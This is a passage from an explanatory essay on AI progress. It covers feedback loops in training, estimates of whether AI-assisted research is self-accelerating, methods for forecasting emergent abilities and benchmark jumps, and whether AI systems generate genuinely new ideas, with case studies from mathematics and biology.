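Another method is to keep all the text, so that each new model learns from the original and from the output of every earlier model. After 99 generations, the original makes up only 1% of the pool, but the fact's frequency stays near its starting value, with a typical deviation of no more than 25%. This is because each generation adds a smaller share to the pool than the one before, so its random errors have less effect. If each model learned only from the previous model's output, the typical deviation after 100 generations would be more than 300%, because most rare facts would have vanished and a few would have become common.

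This calculation covers only random errors. If every model makes the same mistake, that mistake can fill most of the pool when all the text is kept. The original text can stop a decline, but models can learn from it only what they could have learned at the start. Avoiding collapse is therefore much easier than getting each round to add more than the last.

### What an outside checker adds

A checker changes the calculation because it removes wrong statements more often than right ones. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to some set of questions are correct. A checker keeps 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and the next model trains on what is left. If each model is as accurate as its training text, accuracy changes like this:

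| Round | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | – |
| 1 | 69% | 49 |
| 2 | 95% | 26 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4 |

Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9, the rate at which the checker keeps right answers divided by the rate at which it keeps wrong ones. If the model checks its own work and accepts its own mistakes as correct, it keeps right and wrong answers equally often, so the ratio is 1 and nothing improves. Zweiger and colleagues similarly argue that methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident are limited by how well the model can already judge.

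The checker must therefore use information the model doesn't have, and in most of these systems it does. KernelEvolve runs each program on real hardware and measures its speed. SEAL compares answers with ones people had already written. NELL's extractors, by contrast, retrained on the same store, so they could all accept the same wrong phrase.

In this example, the gains shrink even with a good checker, because the model runs out of mistakes to correct. They could grow if the model kept moving to harder questions. A model that solves one hard problem in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts for each verified solution. If training on those solutions raises its success rate to one in 500, each new solution takes about 500. This feedback continues for as long as someone or something supplies problems that are slightly too hard for the model and a way to check the answers. That is easiest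 in the fields where Lenat thought programs could experiment by themselves, such as mathematics and programming.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, a much larger loop than any of these experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the feedback in this loop is. They ask whether it produces self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

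Their basic measure, the same as p in the growth equation, is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when the level of technology rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself only if p is above 1. In ordinary industries, from farming to computer chips, p is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. AI adds another way for progress to accelerate, since a better model can help with the research.

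Cunningham and colleagues divide this route into three links:

- **From research effort to better methods.** Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given ability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency.
- **From better methods to ability.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
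- **From ability to research effort.** This is the least certain link: how much more research a laboratory gets done when its model gains one point.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must produce at least another 1% of research effort, so each full point must add about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On this calculation, Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

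The best available estimate is lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

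At 9%, the loop returns a little under 0.6% for every 1% put in. That is too little for the loop to sustain itself, but by the formula for chains of ideas, 1/(1 − R), it would still more than double the growth that comes from hiring people and buying chips.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and published estimates differ. The table keeps the other assumptions the same and uses four growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

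| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The highest estimate's 9% per point is probably too high, though it would already be enough if it were right. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers put their gains at 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point, below every threshold in the table. Engineering is also just one part of research, so a large gain there speeds up the whole process by a smaller factor.

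The average over 16 points can also hide a rise in how much each point adds. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a METR (2026) research note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories have measured

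Most of the companies' own figures measure how much researchers use AI, which is easier to count than what they discover with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which is hard to interpret without the starting share.

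Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart of what the median researcher spends on coding agents. Spending was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. It rose steeply from late July, which Willison guesses is when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the steep rise began when a new tool arrived, and learning need not have sped up then.

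Tests of research skill are more relevant to the calculation, and their results are mixed. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of people, models released in 2025 won 50% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Models also generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they failed most of the complex debugging tasks.

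Such uneven skills could make progress speed up briefly and then slow. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If that step needed only a tenth as much computing, the total would fall from 100 units to 55. If it needed no computing at all, the total would still be 50, so overall efficiency could at most double. The first large reduction would look like the start of a take-off to outside observers, but progress would then slow down until AI learned to improve the other step too.

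A shortage of computing power could hold progress back in the same way. Some improvements to training methods help only in very large models, and researchers need computing time to test ideas, however quickly AI produces them. AI could also get much better at tasks with clear scores, including parts of its own development, while improving slowly at work that is hard to check.

*From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work, as long as enough people and machines work in parallel. A company that triples its computing power every year may release better models faster even if its feedback stays below the threshold. To distinguish the effect of feedback from that of added resources, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running models for research, and to measure in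 randomised trials how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model.

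## Whether a jump can be forecast before it happens

Before training a new model, a developer may want to forecast its training loss, its score on a particular task, or the date when some model will first show a new ability. Forecasts of loss have a good record. Task scores are harder to forecast, and there is no agreed method for forecasting dates.

### Training loss

As models grow, their loss falls towards a minimum along the same kind of curve that Gu and colleagues fitted to web text. For a model with N parameters, trained on an amount of text that suits its size,

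L = cN^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the minimum loss, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The developer estimates c and α from small models. If the part of the loss above L₀ is 1.0 at 100 million parameters and 0.8 at 1 billion, it should be 0.64 at 10 billion and about 0.51 at 100 billion.

OpenAI fitted such a curve to small models' loss on its own code, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that the loss of their two largest models spiked during training but still ended on their curve.

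Developers can't tell from a loss forecast which tasks a model will be able to do. OpenAI therefore also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training had finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published forecast, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate, but OpenAI claimed this accuracy only for problems that several smaller models already solved often enough to measure. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, models had done worse as they got larger until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still.

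### Success rates close to zero

Schaeffer and colleagues' longer tests showed that a model scoring zero may still succeed occasionally. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one success.

| True success rate | 100 tries | 3,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 26% | nearly 100% |
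| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 63% |

A researcher who allows 3,000 tries can therefore usually tell a model that succeeds once in 1,000 from one that never succeeds.

Hu and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method called PassUntil. A model keeps answering the same question until it gets one or two correct answers or reaches a limit of about 100,000 tries. If it takes K tries to get two correct answers, the estimated success rate is 2/K. A single estimate is rough because K typically varies by about 70% around its average, but averaging over many questions reduces the error.

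They assumed that the success rate rises with the number of parameters N as exp(−cN^(−α)), much like the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used for all-or-nothing scores. They fitted it to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. One version used a single curve for the whole test, while another fitted a separate curve for each question and also used the loss on the correct answers.

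| Test | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first set of models | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second set | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The errors are percentages of the actual rate, and the paper's abstract gives only the smallest, 0.05%. The forecasts covered only a small increase in scale, since the target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times as much training computation. All the success rates were still below 6%, so the experiment tested forecasts of the start of a rise, not its steep part.

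The formula failed on another group of eight tasks, which asked models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, performance improved increasingly faster than the formula predicted. The other three had too few measurable results because the smallest models failed even after 100,000 tries.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same task. For example, let N be a model's size relative to the smallest model. Suppose that one mechanism succeeds at a rate of exp(−5N^(−0.1)) and another at exp(−20N^(−0.6)), and that the model's score comes from the better one.

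| Model size | First mechanism | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | near 0 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 28% |

A forecaster who fitted the scores up to size 10 would predict 4.3% at size 100, but the actual score would be 28%. The forecaster could not detect the second mechanism from the earlier scores. Hu and colleagues found that two mechanisms fitted their curves well, but they did not look for those mechanisms inside the models. They also proved that a chain of reasoning steps has the opposite effect if each step follows the formula. The slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole chain, so the chain improves more slowly than the formula predicts.

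PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because guessing already scores 25% when there are four options. A researcher would need about 750,000 answers for a rise from 25.0% to 25.1% to equal two standard errors. Forecasters also have to predict how much probability a model gives to each wrong option, because that affects whether it picks the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

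Repeated sampling can measure what current models can do without showing what their successors will do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The share of problems that GPT-5 solved at least once seemed to be levelling off below 50%. Together, all the models Epoch had tested had solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that they would stay below 70% however many times they were run. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, two newer models had reached about 87% on the easier tiers by June 2026, although Epoch had corrected many of the problems by then.

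### Moving the threshold to weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to forecast a threshold from models that are still guessing. Finetuning is further training on examples of one task. It moves the threshold to weaker models, and more examples move it further. The method has four steps:

1. Take copies of a small model from different stages of its training.
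2. Finetune each copy on different numbers of examples, going down to a few hundred.
3. For each number of examples, D, estimate the training loss E at which scores begin to rise.
4. Fit the curve E = k(log D)^α + C, and extend it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. Copies of the 3-billion-parameter model scored at or near chance on four tasks, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models passed the threshold during training. On every task, the loss threshold forecast from the smallest model was within 0.1 of the true one.

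Snell and colleagues then left out the better-trained copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. The last column converts their results into time for a company that triples its training computation every year.

| Task | Extra computation needed to reach the threshold | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 16 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 15 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 9 months |
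| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 7 months |

Snell and colleagues compare this with the roughly 1,000-fold range of OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts, which would correspond to more than six years. But those forecasts covered problems that small models could already sometimes solve. The new method was somewhat erratic. One of the mathematics forecasts failed even though forecasts from both weaker and stronger copies succeeded.

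They also made a forecast for a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a larger model trained on the same data would pass the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test. They put the threshold at a loss about 0.15 lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss would change the required size by a factor of almost three, so a forecast can be accurate in loss and still be imprecise about size.

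Finetuning also requires a known task and examples, so a developer cannot use it to forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Tasks that follow no trend

Successful forecasts on a few chosen tasks don't show how many tasks are predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple curve. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or suddenly took off. Simple forecasts therefore failed on 61% of the tasks, but sudden jumps explain only some of those failures.

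To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text, and the choice of text could reverse the result. When they measured loss on web text, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner on a question-answering task than models trained on another collection, C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner.

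Whether a trend appeared also depended on how the experiment was set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second project, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular with more data or a better design, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

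*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites a more encouraging result, that the link Du and colleagues observed between loss and ability also held across different model designs, as long as the training data was the same. This helps a developer who plans to train a larger version of the same model, but is less useful to one who also plans to improve the data. Training done after the main run also makes forecasting harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that it can substantially change scores without any increase in the computation used for the main run.

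### Training the same model again

Even a perfect forecast of the average result can fail to predict the result of a single training run. A model starts with random parameters and reads its training text in a random order, both set by a number called the random seed. For the addition task in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers trained models of each size with 200 different seeds, and the models fell into a good group and a bad one. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

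There was also a real threshold in the number of layers. Models with fewer than three never learned to add numbers longer than those in their training examples, whatever the random seed. With three layers, some runs succeeded, though most did not until the models were much larger. A developer who trained only one three-layer model would probably have seen it fail and wrongly concluded that three layers were too few.

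To see how much this limits forecasts, suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and the forecaster knows the exact chance of success at each size.

| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that the first success comes at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 9% |

The best guess is size 3, and it would be wrong about two times in three. The forecaster could still give accurate odds, and a developer needs those odds to decide when to start testing for a dangerous ability.

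To avoid training large models hundreds of times, the same researchers imitated repeated runs with Qwen2.5 models. They replaced a model's final layer with random numbers, then trained the model further on a mixture of news and questions like those in MMLU, repeating this with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, almost every run scored near zero because the models did not produce valid answers. At 10%, some runs still failed while others reached or beat the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. The runs' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, with no sign of two groups.

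In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when jumps occur in Pythia models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the exact time varied with the seed.

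In each successful run, the probability of the right answer rose abruptly between two saved copies of the model, as useful attention patterns appeared. When the researchers put these patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability. The main obstacle was therefore learning which parts of the text to attend to, as it was when Zucchet and colleagues' models learned facts.

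Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used an attention pattern to forecast induction in 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. Induction means noticing that B followed A earlier in a text and predicting B when A appears again. The warning sign was a component that attends to the previous word. It usually formed about 975 training steps before induction appeared, or roughly 15% of the training run. The runs developed this component in almost the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

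The same sign could also give false alarms. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous word was useful for another reason, and prevented ten models from learning induction. The component still appeared in all ten. A stricter rule, based on more of the mechanism behind induction, gave no false alarms. This is good evidence that researchers can forecast a sudden change if they know how the ability works, but nobody knows the mechanism behind most abilities of large models. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose warning signs are already known.

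### A steady index and a rapidly rising test

Forecasting the date of a new ability also requires predicting how fast the whole field will advance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

The highest score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through these two points gives 162.4 for June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5, which came out that day, scored 162.5. This forecast is unusually accurate, but it uses scores from Epoch's later data, and the scores available in August 2025 might have been slightly different.

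The same method would have failed a year earlier. The best scores at that time were 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A line through them predicts 133.4 for August 2025, about 17 points too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* uses more data and puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year, which still gives a forecast of only 139. Progress sped up roughly when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the old trend contained no information about a training method that companies had not yet used.

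Scores on individual tests change much less evenly than the index. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, contains problems that can take a specialist several days to solve.

| Model | Release | Index | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 146.4 | 6% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 38% | original |
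| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | about 88% | corrected |

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* records the o4-mini result, which was the best when Epoch announced Tier 4 in July 2025. The next two results come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last comes from Digital Applied. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for that model, or all but one of the 43 problems. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which cites Epoch's data, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol later that month.

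The index can rise steadily while scores on single tests jump, for the same reason that a benchmark score rises gradually when its questions vary in difficulty. If models went straight from 0% to 100% on each of 40 tests, at evenly spaced levels of ability, their average score would rise in regular steps of 2.5 points. Scores on real tests rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. Epoch also adjusts for difficulty, so the index can keep rising after models have mastered many of its tests.

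Part of the rise on Tier 4 came from corrections to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of Tier 4 problems was faulty and no model could score on them, the highest possible score on the original set was 58%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% meant it had solved about 66% of the sound problems.

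With this adjustment, an S-shaped curve through the results for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro predicts 82% for a model with Claude Fable 5's index score, close to the reported 88%. On the same curve, a rise from 10% to 90% takes about 19 index points, or 16 months at 14 points a year. The rapid rise on Tier 4 is therefore roughly what steady progress on the index would produce. But this calculation uses hindsight, and the two earlier scores come from only 48 problems.

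OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. That access doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4 Pro's result, since the model solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld.

A forecaster can draw such a curve only if the ability has a test and some models have already scored above zero on it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduced a test of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Two solved problems are too few to show how steep the curve will be.

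*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to predict when AI would reach particular milestones, but became an audit of the data available for that. It found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale, that testing procedures changed, and that many results depended on a few sources. For example, anyone who drew a line from FrontierMath's 38% in March to 88% in June without adjusting for the corrected problems would overestimate the pace of progress.

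### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how well AI would do on three benchmarks by June 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress. The specialists had given the results that models achieved a probability of 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY.

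Each of these results was fairly plausible by the experts' own estimates, but the chance of all three would have been only about 2% if they had been independent. They were not independent, because one general improvement in language models could raise all three scores. The results are therefore weaker evidence of bias than three separate mistakes would be.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that another group did better, with median forecasts that were about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. Their forecasts were fairly close on two other benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some forecasters had reasoned from Cybench's difficulty instead of extending its existing trend. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise describes the previous year's combined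 forecast as about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue growth.

Forecasts can also conflict. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, experts forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Their median forecast was a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Even if that increase took a full year, the same rate of growth would reach eight hours by early 2028. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028. A group's medians don't have to be consistent with one another, but these suggest that many experts expected progress to slow after 2026.

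## Whether stored knowledge turns into new ideas

Most benchmarks have known answers, so a high score cannot show that a system has produced an idea people lacked. Someone has to judge the idea itself, and four tests help:

- **New to people:** nobody already had the idea, in print or in private.
- **Correct:** a proof, an experiment or an observation supports it.
- **Worth having:** people who know the subject would want it.
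- **Reached without people supplying the key step:** people may pose the question, but the system has to find the part that an expert who had read the literature would still lack.

A calculator can easily pass three of them. When it adds two random 30-digit numbers, it almost certainly produces a new, correct result without help, but nobody wants that result. AM came up with prime numbers, but they were new only to AM. Lenat helped Eurisko with its winning fleet.

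### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an American information scientist, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. He got the idea entirely from published papers. *EpiphaNet* describes how he did it:

1. He searched the medical literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous (thick) blood and stiff red blood cells.
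2. These reports suggested looking at research on the properties of blood, so he searched it for titles that did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of those papers showed that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
4. He combined the two findings. If patients have thick blood and fish oil thins blood, fish oil might help them.

Another link was platelet aggregation, the clumping of the cell fragments that help blood clot. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), nobody had directly connected the research on Raynaud's with the research on fish oil. Researchers call the search for such missing connections literature-based discovery.

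Swanson's conclusion was a hypothesis, because thick blood could accompany the disease without causing its symptoms, in which case thinning it would not help patients' fingers. Testing this required a trial in patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 32 people to fish oil or olive oil and measured the blood flow in their fingers at several temperatures. *EpiphaNet* calls the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's therapeutically useful.

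The idea therefore arguably passes the first three tests, but a person put it together. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that Swanson analysed the titles by hand. Both halves of the idea were already in print, but no one made the connection until someone read them together. A store of knowledge can hold the parts of a discovery without producing it, so the timing of a discovery may depend more on who is searching than on how much the store contains.

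### A thousand candidates ahead of the right one

Software can find the shared terms easily. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeats Swanson's search using article titles, after removing every paper that belongs to both subjects. The Raynaud's titles contain 4,554 different terms and the fish oil titles 1,059, but they share only 27, including "blood viscosity", "platelet aggregation" and "vascular reactivity", which Swanson had identified.

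A list of 27 is short enough for a person to check, but the search that produced it starts with both the disease and the remedy, which researchers call closed discovery. In open discovery, the program gets only the disease and has to find the remedy, which is much harder. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranks everything that shares links with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared links and 1,512th by a statistical measure of how informative those links are. Magnesium, another of Swanson's discoveries, came 166th and 458th for migraine on the same two measures.

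These ranks are not counts of false candidates, because the lists also included known relationships and possibly good ideas that nobody had tested. Still, a laboratory that tested ten candidates a year, starting at the top of the first list, would need about a century to reach fish oil.

One weakness of such lists is that a shared term does not show the direction of an effect. If fish oil thickened blood, the titles could still share the same 27 terms, but the medical advice would be the opposite. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore recommends working with claims and their evidence instead of words that occur together. A language model could extract ⟨fish oil, lowers, blood viscosity⟩ from a paper and reject candidates whose effects are in the wrong direction.

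Better extraction would shorten the list, but doubling the stored knowledge would still roughly quadruple the pairs to consider, while the number of laboratories would stay the same. Discoveries would grow as fast as the pairs only if the system also got better at choosing which pairs to test. Buehler's self-expanding graphs have this problem too, since nobody checked whether their surprising links were true.

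Most evaluations of these systems have not tested whether they produce new ideas. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that researchers almost always evaluate a system by having it repeat Swanson's earliest findings. *Large-Scale Validation of Hypothesis Generation Systems via Candidate Ranking* (2018) explains that the systems get only information from before Swanson's discovery. This stops a program from copying the answer, but its developers know the answer and can adjust it until it suggests fish oil.

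### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is a better place to look for new ideas from machines, because a proof can be checked without a laboratory, but an old result can still be mistaken for a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The search was useful, but its results failed the first test.

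FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Bloom later built with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom chose its 68 problems from the 652 that were still open on his site in August 2026. He included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each answer must be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The models work without internet access or human guidance, but they have an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

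In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, 74 and 126, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Question | Answer | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
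| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if its finite parts are as close as we like to needing two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from a large set always involve many different prime factors? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can certain limits on a network's links grow at every rational power from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

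Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. If the doubling continues to n numbers, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets in which the largest number is only about 0.22 of 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that this fraction could not get arbitrarily close to zero. Astra proved that it can. The proof uses a sequence of matrices, but does not show how many numbers a set needs before its fraction falls below a chosen value.

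These results pass the second test as well as any result can, since the main remaining risks are a bug in Lean or a mistake in translating the question. They also do well on the third, because Bloom chose the problems before anyone knew which ones a model would solve. The novelty of the proofs is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a solution to an open problem often combines known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a familiar method. Astra's short proof for problem 548 counts the same arrangements in two ways and compares the totals. Experts have not yet worked out how the much harder proof for problem 571 relates to earlier work.

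People also supplied every question, so even solving all 68 problems would not show that a model can choose problems worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that coming up with the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it.

### The enzyme that a Copenhagen group already knew

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses. The search was for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists value them as tools, and many probably remain unnoticed in public databases.

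In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they expected a language model to help. Ordinary software sorts DNA sequences by features people have listed in advance, so it misses anything odd that isn't on the list. An expert would notice it, but cannot read billions of sequences.

About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching. According to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, they examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on 20. One agent read a stretch of DNA directly as a string of letters and noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for similar systems. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned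 into a gene-editing tool. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the instructions had not mentioned repeats.

Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and the array of repeats. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the claim of novelty depended on the other two parts.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. According to his account in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised filed a patent that included them in 2023. His group identified the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's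 announcement but had not published the work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, confirmed that many specialists knew about these systems.

Mestre had also used Claude for years and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre later told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he now thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

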